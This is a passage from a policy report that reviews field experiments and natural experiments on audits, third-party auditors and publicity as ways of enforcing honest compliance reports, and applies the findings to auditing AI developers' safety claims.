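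Missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points on average, which Olken could not distinguish from no effect. But the margin of error is wide. For invitations, it runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 5, so participation could have worked as well as the audits did. The kind of spending that villagers protected is a stronger reason not to rely on them.

Invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points and had no effect on missing materials. Wages were only about a fifth of spending on the roads, so total missing spending hardly changed. Project teams often persuaded villagers to work for free as a contribution to the community, then billed for their wages. A worker who discovered this at a meeting could demand the money. If the team stole gravel, everyone in the village got a slightly worse road, and nobody had much reason to confront powerful neighbours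 over it.

Olken doubts the alternative explanation that villagers could see missing wages more easily than missing gravel, because their suspicions of corruption were correlated with inflated prices for materials but had almost no connection with missing wages. The invitations also did less to protect wages where more of the workers came from other villages and so could not attend. Olken calls this result speculative because he did not assign the workers at random. Together, though, the results fit the free-riding that theory predicts. By the same logic, a company's customers should be better at policing its claims about their bills than its claims about preventing a disaster that might harm everyone.

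The comment forms worked only when the village government was not involved in distributing them. When schoolchildren took the forms home, missing spending fell by 5 to 9 points, although some of these estimates are not statistically significant at the usual level. When neighbourhood heads distributed the forms, missing spending did not fall. Those forms were also more favourable, with an average rating of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.39 for forms distributed through schools, even though more money was missing in the villages where the heads distributed them. The heads had apparently given the forms to people who would approve of the project. A firm that decides which outsiders may examine its work, or which of their comments to publish, could bias the feedback in a similar way.

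### Publicity on both sides of the comparison

Every village in Olken's experiment, including those in the control group, already had to present its accounts in public. Olken therefore measured the effect of getting more people to take part in an existing system of disclosure, not the effect of disclosure itself. The experiment cannot show whether audits work better than transparency, or how much more money would have gone missing if the accounts had stayed private. With public accounts and a 4% chance of an audit, more than a quarter of the spending was still unexplained.

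The audits also relied on publicity. The auditors read their results to a special village meeting, where the officials had to answer for them. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, and those who had stolen money were more likely to have to return it in public. Olken had no group in which the auditors reported only to the government, so it is unknown how much of the effect depended on the meeting.

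Olken also did not test rare random audits. His experiment raised the audit probability from 4% to 100% without testing any level in between. Olken suggests that a probability of 25% or 50% might achieve most of the benefit for less money, which is plausible if each additional percentage point deters less than the one before. But the experiment provides no direct evidence for this, and it would be a mistake to cite the 8-point effect as evidence of what auditing one firm in ten would achieve.

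### Norwegian importers that audited themselves

Unlike the road teams, who could not admit theft in their reports, firms in a Norwegian experiment could freely admit a violation. For *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Telle (2012) worked with Norway's environmental agency as it began to enforce rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys, electronics and building products. The agency knew little about which of the roughly 2,000 importers on its list complied, so it chose firms at random.

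Officials visited some firms and filled in a form about each firm's products, waste handling and knowledge of the rules. Other firms received the same form and completed it themselves. Officials at the agency then judged from each form whether the firm had broken the rules. Between 2008 and 2010 the agency carried out 114 on-site audits and 420 of these self-audits.

The on-site audits found at least one violation in 54% of cases and the self-audits in 30%. Because firms were randomly assigned to one kind of audit or the other, the two groups should have contained about the same share of violators. The self-audits therefore missed about 44% of the violators that a visit would have caught, and a larger share of all violators if the visiting officials also overlooked some.

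This is good evidence that firms overstate their compliance, but it does not show that they lied. Some may have misunderstood the rules, perhaps because they made little effort to understand them. The agency did not record how serious each violation was, so the unreported violations could have been worse or milder than the reported ones. The firms sent their forms only to the agency, so the experiment cannot show whether publication would have made them more candid.

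The number of firms that did admit a violation is also striking. The agency normally responds to a first violation with a warning letter and punishes only firms that then fail to correct it. This leniency probably encouraged firms to admit violations, as the theory of self-reporting predicts. Even so, many firms did not report violations for which they would have faced little penalty.

### Auditors paid by the plants they inspect

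An enforcer that distrusts self-reports may require firms to hire an outside auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat has required this since 1996 for plants with high pollution potential. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures its pollution and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that audits in this market had largely stopped providing information. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors evidently saved money by skipping some of the measurements.

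The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 233 of them used a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges carried out unannounced backchecks on a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
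- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also ran backchecks at some of the control plants, without warning the auditors there. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, and 73% as just within it, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. In the backchecks, 59% of plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that narrow band. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

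The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the reform did not simply attract more honest auditors. The same firm's truthfulness could vary between plants, depending on who paid it and whether anyone might repeat its work.

Six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the reformed system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants. A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread. A few very dirty control plants account for part of this gap, which falls to 0.14 or 0.11 depending on the level at which extreme readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine because these plants had long records of violations.

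More truthful audits did not bring many more plants into compliance. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the reduction in pollution came from the worst polluters, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from a truthful audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%.

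The auditors in Gujarat reported to a regulator that could shut plants down, not to a public meeting as in Indonesia. Accurate audits can therefore change behaviour without publicised findings if the enforcer has strong penalties and uses them. Where legal penalties are weak, as in the Javanese villages, enforcement depends more on publicity.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes only as a package, because they had too few plants to test each one separately. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, hint at the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution under the reformed system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonuses began. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck also became more accurate at control plants, perhaps because they realised that they could be backchecked there too. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another.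 Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still gain business by being lenient, despite the backchecks.

This makes it risky to borrow only one part of the reform. Illinois will require large AI developers to hire their own independent auditors. Gujarat's old system had the same feature, which gave auditors a reason to please their clients. A well-known audit firm with many clients may have more reputation to protect than a small laboratory in Ahmedabad. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation is a stronger safeguard in concentrated markets, but they cite recent American experience with auditors and credit rating agencies as a sign that it is not enough. Their own reform might also weaken over time, for example if backcheckers began to collude with the auditors.

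### Second records and the threat of an audit

The largest of the four experiments dealt with individual income tax. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. Some taxpayers also received letters threatening a 50% or 100% chance of an audit, far above the normal rate.

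The study distinguishes between income that only the taxpayer reports and income that a third party, such as an employer, also reports to the tax authority. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010) attributes the low overall evasion rate mainly to third-party reporting, and less to moral reluctance to cheat. Telle puts evasion at about 2.8% of tax liabilities. In the working paper, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) found that both past audits and threatening letters raised self-reported income, and that letters stating a higher probability of audit had more effect.

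Denmark's low rate of evasion is therefore much better evidence for the value of a second record than for the idea that people can be trusted to report on themselves. Some claims in AI developers' safety documentation have a second record, such as the timesheets of OpenAI's outside testers. A claim about how thoroughly staff reviewed internal logs may have none, so auditing it is more important.

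The response to the letters was in the expected direction, but Telle describes the effects as surprisingly small, given how high the threatened audit probabilities were. He puts the effect of a past audit at only about 1% of income. Kleven and colleagues call the effect of a past audit substantial, but they are describing its effect on self-reported income, which is only the part of a taxpayer's income that is easy to misreport, so a small change in total income can be a large change in that part.

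An experiment in Norway found no sign that warning letters improved compliance. The environmental agency wrote to a random group of importers before it began its audits, reminding them of the rules and announcing that it would check more firms. It later found violations at 41% of the firms that had received the letter and 33% of those that had not. The difference could be due to chance, and it shrinks to 2 percentage points after adjusting for the year and the type of firm.

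Telle suspects that the agency's leniency was to blame. If the first violation brings only a warning, a firm can wait to fix a problem until an inspector finds it. Unlike the Danish letters, this one also did not give the probability of an audit. Some firms may not have read or believed the letter.

Actual audits had a clearer effect. The agency selected many of the audited firms again a year later and found violations at 26% of them, compared with 41% of firms that had not been audited the year before. An on-site visit reduced the chance of a violation the following year by 28 percentage points, and a self-audit by 12. The visited firms may have learned what the rules required, and may also have realised that they would not get another warning. Either way, an enforcer that audits a few firms each year should not assume that the rest will improve as much as the ones it visits.

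Threatening an audit can even backfire. Telle cites a Minnesota experiment by Joel Slemrod and colleagues in which taxpayers received a letter announcing a higher chance of an audit. Among those with high incomes, reported tax fell sharply compared with the control group. One possible explanation, which could also apply to large companies, is that taxpayers with good advisers see an audit as a negotiation and start with a low offer.

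These experiments do not show how often an enforcer must audit to keep statements accurate. The Danish letters varied the stated audit probability, but the lowest was 50%, about twice the 26% in the theoretical example. The Gujarat backchecks come closest to testing less frequent random checks, since auditors knew that only one reading in five would be repeated. But those backchecks targeted the auditors, not the firms, and were combined with better pay and assigned clients.

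### Large firms and claims that need judgement

All four experiments involved fairly small players. The Gujarat plants had reported capital investment of less than about $2 million, and the Indonesian teams were villagers managing a single road. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can contest an auditor's findings for years, or offer the auditor a well-paid job. It also has a more valuable reputation and many more employees who might reveal violations. The experiments cannot show which of these differences matters most, so an audit's effect on such a company could be larger or smaller than the effects they measured.

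They were also short. Olken warns that villages might learn to bribe auditors who kept coming back, and suggests rotating them. This could be a bigger problem in an industry with few firms and few qualified auditors, who will all soon know each other.

Nobody could repeat these experiments on AI developers in the same form, because with five companies in an audit group and five in a control group, ordinary differences between the companies would hide any effect of the audits. An enforcer could instead tell each developer which half of the topics in its next safety report, chosen at random, auditors will examine, and later check a sample of claims from both halves. A developer might take care over the announced topics at the expense of the others, as the Javanese teams may have switched from theft to nepotism. That would make the comparison imperfect, but it would be useful to know whether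 it happened.

Claims that depend on judgement are harder to check. The researchers in Indonesia and India could check reports by digging up a road or sampling a chimney's emissions. OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy rested partly on expert opinion and proxy tests, and two honest auditors with full access might disagree about it. If they did, a backcheck could not distinguish a dishonest auditor from one with a different opinion. Accuracy bonuses might even do harm by rewarding auditors for guessing what the second auditor would say.

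Auditors can still check the facts behind a judgement, such as whether the experts were consulted before the release, what they wrote, and whether the company left out contrary results. The Indonesian results are somewhat encouraging because, although the auditors mostly found faults in paperwork, villages with better administrative scores had less money missing, by about 5.5 percentage points for each standard deviation. But the village teams had little practice at producing convincing records, whereas a large company with a compliance department could keep perfect files on a badly reasoned decision.

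## Studies of what happens when findings are made public

Olken's auditors read their results aloud at a village meeting and the auditors in Gujarat reported only to a regulator, but neither experiment varied how much the public learned. The evidence on publicity comes mostly from natural experiments, in which a rule, a lottery or a new technology exposes some people to publicity but not others who are otherwise similar. The clearest effects come from publicising what government inspectors found. Publishing people's own reports has had smaller or less certain effects, and in Japan it led some taxpayers to report less accurately.

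### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers that break safety rules. According to Johnson's 2017 working paper, federal and state inspectors reach less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces covered by these rules each year, and an average inspection between 2009 and 2012 led to about $4,600 in penalties. The expected fine was therefore under $50 per workplace per year, which should deter very little.

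In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever the penalties from an inspection reached $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The releases described the violations and fines, and went to local newspapers and trade publications. David Michaels, who ran OSHA at the time, called the policy "regulation by shaming".

Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to measure the effect of this publicity. An employer with $41,000 in penalties is probably not much worse than one with $39,000, but is much more likely to appear in the local paper. Comparing what happened after cases just above and just below the cutoff should therefore isolate the effect of the press release. The method fails if employers or inspectors can influence which side of the cutoff a penalty falls on, but OSHA never announced the cutoff, and Johnson found no suspicious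 cluster of penalties on either side.

Johnson looked mainly at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, whose managers and workers were the most likely to see the news. Regional offices did not follow the rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 26 percentage points. It also reduced the violations that inspectors later found at these neighbouring workplaces by 0.45 on average. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives about 1.7 fewer violations per press release, a 73% fall from the average of 2.36 among neighbours of employers just below the cutoff.

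Several checks support the result. Johnson found about the same effect when he counted only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, so the press releases did not just change which workplaces were inspected. The improvement lasted for the full three years he studied. He found no effect when he repeated the analysis with made-up cutoffs. Before 2009, penalties above $40,000 affected neighbours only in the regions that already used that cutoff for press releases.

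Accidents also fell, which suggests that employers did more than tidy up for inspectors. Inspections that followed a death, or an accident that put at least three workers in hospital, were 47% less common around employers just above the cutoff than around those just below it. The estimate is imprecise because these accidents are rare. If publicity had no effect, there would be about a 4% probability of a difference this large.

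### How one release could equal 210 inspections

Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release does. His working paper gave a figure of at least 40, counting only workplaces within 5 kilometres. In a later presentation, Johnson (2022) counted workplaces up to 50 kilometres away and estimated that they improved about 75% as much as they would have if OSHA had inspected each one. The equivalent number of inspections depends heavily on how many other workplaces hear the news, so it would be much lower in an industry with few firms. For example, if there are five AI developers, a finding about one can deter at most four others.

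The comparison also leaves out the cost of finding violations to publicise. Writing a press release takes little work once an inspector has documented the violations, but OSHA carried out roughly 100 inspections for each one that led to a penalty above the cutoff. Publicity made those inspections far more valuable, but OSHA could not have saved money by replacing them with press releases.

Employers just below the cutoff had also been inspected and fined, so Johnson measured what publicity adds to an inspection, not what it achieves alone. The press releases, like the restaurant grades in Los Angeles, reported what an inspector had found, not what employers said about their own compliance. The study is strong evidence that publicising inspectors' findings works, but it does not show that employers would have told the truth if OSHA had asked them to publish their own violations.

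Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, told Safety+Health in *'Regulation by Shaming'* that the releases might work only briefly. Johnson's three years of data are some evidence against this. Foulke also objected that an employer could have a hundred lesser violations and still escape publicity if its total penalty was small. That is a fair criticism of any cutoff, and an enforcer could avoid it by publishing every audit result.

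### Why the neighbours responded

Press releases reduced violations only where unions were strong. In counties where inspectors had met unions more often than in the median county, a release led to 3.9 fewer violations at neighbouring workplaces, but it had no detectable effect in the other counties. Johnson found the same contrast between states with and without "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues even when a union bargains for them. He concludes that employers improved safety because they feared how workers might respond to bad publicity, for example by demanding safer conditions or higher pay, or by leaving.

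Places with strong unions differ from other places in many ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Managers might instead have read about a neighbour's fine and decided that OSHA was getting stricter. Johnson offers two findings against this explanation. The neighbours improved at least as much on rules that the release did not mention as on those it did. Employers named in press releases also seemed to improve more than those just below the cutoff, even though OSHA had inspected and fined both groups. However, he had few such cases. Neither finding rules out that some neighbours expected more inspections of every kind, in which case publicity worked partly by advertising the inspections.

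The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that press releases may become less effective as unions and local newspapers decline. An enforcer in another industry would also need to ask who could pressure companies the way workers do. Skilled staff at AI companies might do so without a union, since they can easily find other jobs.

### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 the Brazilian government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. It held the draws alongside the national lottery and invited journalists, political parties and civic groups to watch. A team of 10 to 15 auditors then spent about ten days in each municipality, examining accounts, visiting building sites and talking to residents. The audit agency also chose at random which federal projects the team would inspect. It put a summary of the findings online and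 sent the results to the media and public prosecutors.

The auditors could expose false records that voters had no way to recognise. In Capelinha, for example, the municipal government had used fake receipts to account for 166,000 reais of medical supplies, and the auditors found no record of the goods entering stock.

Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), studied whether voters punished mayors for such findings. They compared 205 municipalities whose audit results came out before the October 2004 elections with 168 whose results came out afterwards. All had mayors eligible for a second term, and the lottery had decided the timing, so the two groups should have been similar. On average, releasing the results before the election made no statistically significant difference to the mayor's chance of re-election.

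The average effect on re-election combined losses for some mayors and gains for others. When auditors reported two violations linked to corruption, publishing the results before the election reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and when they reported three, by about 14 points. A single violation did little harm, apparently because voters expected some corruption.

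These estimates are uncertain. They exclude 11 municipalities with more than five violations, and even without them the relationship between violations and lost votes is significant only at the 10% level. When they are included, a straight-line estimate is about half as large and could be due to chance. Other ways of fitting the data also suggest that voters punished mayors with two or three violations, but the study does not measure the size of the effect precisely.

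Audit results affected elections more where there was local radio. In municipalities with one station and two violations, publication before the election cut the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points. Where there was a station and auditors found no corruption, publication raised the chance by 17 points. It gave honest mayors credibility that they could not easily have gained by simply claiming to be honest. The government did not assign radio stations at random, but the results changed little when Ferraz and Finan controlled for differences in education, population, political competition and other local conditions.

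In municipalities audited after the election, mayors won re-election about 40% of the time, with little relation to how much corruption the auditors later found. Journalists, opposition parties and residents had plenty of reasons to expose a corrupt mayor, but without the auditors' findings, voters could not tell the worst mayors from the best.

### Did the audits reduce later corruption?

*Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2017) tests whether audits change how officials behave. It uses later rounds of the lottery to compare municipalities that auditors were visiting for the first time with those they had audited before. Corruption was about 8% lower in the second group. Both groups faced the same lottery, so the 8% is the effect of a previous audit, beyond any deterrence the lottery already provided everywhere.

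Mayors could not know their exact odds of an audit because the government kept changing how many lotteries it held. The chance averaged 1.3% per lottery, but over a four-year term it ranged from 8.6% to 26.4%, depending on the state. Avis and colleagues argue that mayors learned about the risk from their own and their neighbours' experience. In places with local media, having one more neighbouring municipality audited reduced corruption by 7.5%. As with OSHA, news of a finding deterred people whom the auditors had not visited.

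Legal risk seems to have mattered more than elections. A past audit increased the chance of a police crackdown or a conviction by 20%. Avis and colleagues fitted a mathematical model of how mayors and voters behave to the data, and attributed 72% of the fall in corruption to mayors' fear of legal consequences. That share depends on the model's assumptions, and it may include the effect of some damage to reputation outside elections. Still, the finding is consistent with the rise in the number of mayors convicted of misconduct and banned from office, from fewer than 50 in 2004 to more than 400 in 2009. Publicity warned other mayors of this risk.

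The audits did not reduce mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, perhaps because it carried little penalty. Similarly, a firm is unlikely to correct every minor error an auditor reports in its compliance statement unless there is some consequence for not doing so.

Avis and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zamboni and Litschig in which audits were less likely than in Olken's, where they were certain. In 2009 the Brazilian agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. This raised their audit risk by about 20 percentage points and reduced the share of purchases involving waste or corruption by about 20%. The one-in-four chance of an audit was close to the 26% in the earlier theoretical example, but it reduced violations without eliminating them. The municipalities evidently differed in what they stood to gain and lose, so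 no single audit rate would have deterred them all.

### Norwegian tax records online

Norway provides the best evidence that publicity can improve self-reports. Norwegians have had access to each other's reported income, wealth and tax since the nineteenth century, but until 2001 they had to visit a local office and look through a book. That year newspapers put the records online, and people could look up their neighbours from home.

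*Taxes on the Internet* (Bø, Slemrod and Thoresen, 2015) examined how business owners' reported income changed after Norway's tax lists went online. In some municipalities, football clubs and community bands had already been selling printed copies of the lists door to door, so the internet changed access less there. Reported income rose about 3% more among business owners in municipalities where no printed copies had been sold.

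In an earlier version of the paper, Slemrod, Thoresen and Bø (2013) surveyed municipalities, found 31 with catalogues and 106 without, and followed about 370,000 people from 1997 to 2004. They also compared business owners with wage earners, who have little room for evasion because, as in Denmark, third parties report their income. Wage growth was almost identical in the two kinds of municipality, while business owners' reported income grew by 18.4% in places without catalogues and 16.1% in places with them. Adjusted for individual and local differences, the effect was 3.1%, with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

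A simpler comparison between all business owners and all wage earners showed no effect of the internet. Norway went into recession in 2001, which may have hurt businesses more than employees, so the comparison by catalogue is more convincing. But the catalogues were not distributed at random. The places without them were more urban and had faster population growth, and some unmeasured difference might explain part of the 3%.

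No auditor had checked these figures before the newspapers published them, but a neighbour might notice that someone who reported a small income had a large house and a new car. Neighbours could also contact an official tip line, so a business owner had to consider the tax authority as well as gossip. Publicity may have encouraged honesty by helping the authority find people to investigate.

The 3% is also the effect of making records that were already public easier to read. Making secret records public could have a larger effect. The extra tax was worth roughly 0.6 billion kroner a year, or 0.1% of Norway's tax revenue excluding oil, which is a good return on the cost of a website. However, the study used only reported income, so it cannot show how much income business owners continued to hide.

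### Japanese taxpayers who stayed below the line

Japan used to publish information only about people and companies above a threshold, which for companies was 40 million yen of taxable income (about $400,000). Hasegawa, Hoopes and colleagues (2013), in *The Effect of Public Disclosure on Reported Taxable Income*, found that a noticeable number of taxpayers who would have been just over the threshold reported less to stay off the list. Companies that did this were common enough to be nicknamed "39 companies". According to Slemrod and colleagues, they may have wanted to hide their profits from other companies that would drive a harder bargain if they knew.

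Japan stopped publishing companies' reported income in the mid-2000s. Hasegawa and colleagues found no evidence that reported income then fell, as it should have if publication had been making companies report more honestly. A Japanese company's customers could not easily estimate its taxable profit, so they were much less able to spot a false report than neighbours in Norway were. For firms near the disclosure threshold, publication added a reason to misreport without adding much risk of exposure.

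OSHA's cutoff also triggered publicity at a fixed amount, but penalties did not bunch below it because inspectors set them and employers did not know the cutoff. In Japan, taxpayers knew the threshold and reported the number that determined whether they crossed it. If a disclosure law applies only to firms that report a certain level of risk, activity or computing power, an enforcer should therefore check the firms just below that level as well as those above it.

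### Drinking-water reports

Since 1999, American water suppliers have had to produce an annual report for customers that lists contaminants and any violations of federal standards. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Only larger utilities had to mail the reports to customers, and these utilities reduced their violations by 30% to 44%. Violations that affected health fell somewhat more.

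In *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) tested whether the single-state result held nationally, using data from 1990 to 2001. They matched similar water systems, compared how their violations changed, and again found that the disclosure requirement reduced health-based violations.

The evidence for this apparent success of self-reporting is weakened by the fact that suppliers produce the data themselves. EDGI's *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement* explains that water systems test their own water and report the results to state regulators, who pass some of the data to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A supplier could reduce the violations in its next report by cleaning the water, or by testing less carefully and leaving out bad results. The EPA itself has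 described the quality of its violation data as very low.

The Massachusetts study shows that public reports reduced recorded violations. Many suppliers may well have improved their water, but concealment is one of the first explanations to check when publicity leads to fewer reported violations. Without independent tests, the study cannot show how much of the drop came from better water. The Norwegian result is easier to interpret because taxpayers reported more income, which cost them money, and concealment is an unlikely explanation when people report something against their own interest.

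The history of the rule also shows that a duty to disclose needs enforcement. A 1974 law had already required suppliers to notify customers of violations, but according to the Transparency Policy Project, they often did not. Congress strengthened the requirement after contaminated water in Milwaukee made 400,000 people ill in 1993.

### Who had checked the facts, and who could punish

| Study | What became public | Who had checked it | Who could punish | Main result |
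|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Serious safety violations | OSHA inspectors | Workers, OSHA | 73% fewer violations at nearby workplaces in the same sector |
| Ferraz and Finan | Audits of municipal spending | Federal auditors | Voters | Re-election chance down 7 points with two violations |
| Avis and colleagues | Audits of municipal spending | Federal auditors | Courts, police, voters | 8% less corruption after an earlier audit |
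| Bø and colleagues | Individuals' reported income | Nobody before publication, but neighbours could compare it with spending | Neighbours, tax authority | Business owners reported about 3% more |
| Hasegawa and colleagues | Tax figures above a threshold | Nobody before publication, apart from ordinary tax enforcement | Tax authority | Some under-reported to avoid publication |
| Bennear and Olmstead | Water suppliers' violations | Mostly the suppliers' own tests | Customers, regulators | 30–44% fewer recorded violations |

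The percentages are not comparable because they measure different things, such as safety violations, stolen public money and undeclared income. But the table can show where the evidence of better behaviour came from. In Johnson's study and that of Avis and colleagues, inspectors or auditors established the facts that became public and also measured the outcome. Ferraz and Finan instead used official election results to measure how voters responded. In the tax and water studies, researchers had to rely largely on what the regulated people reported.

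Verified findings were more believable, but publishing them did not guarantee a response. OSHA's inspectors documented violations just as carefully where unions were weak, yet the press releases had no detectable effect there. Brazilian auditors did the same work in towns without a radio station, but voters there were less likely to punish the wrongdoing the auditors found. An enforcer that pays for audits and then posts the results where few people will see them on its website would waste much of the audits' value.

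Publicity may also be better at enforcing an established obligation than at making people candid about a new one. Angaretis, Galle and colleagues studied a California programme that publishes the names of people with large unpaid tax debts and can suspend their licences. They found that notices led many of these people to pay, but found no evidence that the notices changed the earnings they later reported. Reported earnings depend on how much people earn as well as how honest they are, so this is only weak evidence about candour. The threat of losing a licence may also have mattered more than embarrassment.

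None of these studies randomly varied both audits and publicity, which would be the cleanest way to measure how they interact. The two Brazilian studies come closest, because a lottery determined who was audited and the spread of the findings depended on local media. Together with Johnson's results, they are good evidence that audits and publicity reinforce each other. Audits give readers facts they could not have established themselves, and readers can then impose penalties that are unavailable to auditors. Norway is the closest example of publicity working without prior verification, but neighbours there already had some idea of the truth.

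## How self-reported statements have fared in other regulated fields

A Norwegian could compare a neighbour's tax return with the car outside the house. Readers of most compliance statements have nothing similar to check them against, but regulators in Britain and the United States have still relied on self-reports about forced labour, hiring software, nursing homes, lobbying and military cybersecurity. None of these regulators introduced its rules at random, so the cases can suggest why statements go wrong but cannot prove it.

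### Statements that may say nothing

Section 54 of the UK's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires businesses with an annual turnover of at least £36 million to publish a statement every year on what they have done to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their operations and supply chains. The government left it to readers to check the statements. *Significant reforms to modern slavery reporting requirements*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, attributes compliance since 2015 mainly to scrutiny from stakeholders and to firms' concern for their environmental and social record.

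An official review estimated that over a third of eligible firms did not comply with section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*. The estimate does not measure how many of the other firms' statements were true.

Section 54 requires so little that a one-sentence statement could comply. It lists topics that a statement "may" cover, and DWF, another law firm, points out that it allows a company to report that it has taken no steps at all.

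The government goes further in its guidance, *Transparency in supply chains*, and asks businesses to be open about any abuse they find. But a firm that investigates its suppliers thoroughly will probably find more abuse than one that barely looks, so its statement will read worse. Readers cannot tell a clean supply chain from an unexamined one. Milgrom's buyer has the same difficulty when he does not know how much the salesman knows.

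The review attributed the poor record to a lack of penalties and confusion about what firms had to report. Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act* adds that firms had no deadline for publication and nobody has ever enforced the section. It also gives the law some credit for making managers think about a risk they had neglected. All of these weaknesses were present from the start, so the British record cannot show which did the most harm.

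The Immigration and Asylum Bill, which the government introduced on June 30, 2026, would add required content, deadlines and penalties to section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act. The penalties would be up to £1 million or 1% of turnover, whichever is higher, according to DLA Piper (2026). For a firm with a turnover of £36 million, the maximum would be almost 3% of turnover. Reed Smith's *What reforms to the Modern Slavery Act mean for organisations* describes the reform as an answer to critics who called section 54 a "toothless tiger". A deadline would make missing statements easy to spot, but an enforcer would still need evidence from suppliers to find false ones.

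### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has prohibited employers from using certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

The main result is an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 60 of 120 men and 30 of 75 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a very low ratio can still comply.

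In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers in case the students had missed anything. This produced a total of 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit report.

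Some of the 95% of employers without a report may not be breaking the law, because they may not use such a tool or may use one that falls outside the law. The law applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgement or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties because one of them gives the score more weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and job seekers cannot see how it decided. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that break the law, a result that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

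Employers also had a reason not to publish bad results. A published impact ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. The city can fine an employer at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost far more. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted reports were below 0.8, although people in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall short.

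A larger collection makes the published results look less selective. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, from 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier count because one audit contains many ratios, but some employers evidently did publish unflattering results. However, the researchers found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

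The published audits were often hard to interpret because in 83% of them, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and the auditor has left out 50 applicants of unknown sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would be about 1.27 if the tool had advanced them all, but 0.6 if it had rejected them all. Under the second, worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the reported ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

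Some audits did not measure the tool's effects. In one, the auditor tested the software on made-up applicants whose scores came from a random number generator. The law requires a new audit every year for a tool still in use, but the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports employers had published in 2023. Some employers had erased the earlier report by posting the new one at the same web address.

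Local Law 144 also requires an audit, so it is a poor test of what readers can do with a firm's own statements. It does show how an audit law can go wrong, because the employer decides whether it needs an audit, hires the auditor and controls whether anyone sees the result.

### When a second office checked the first

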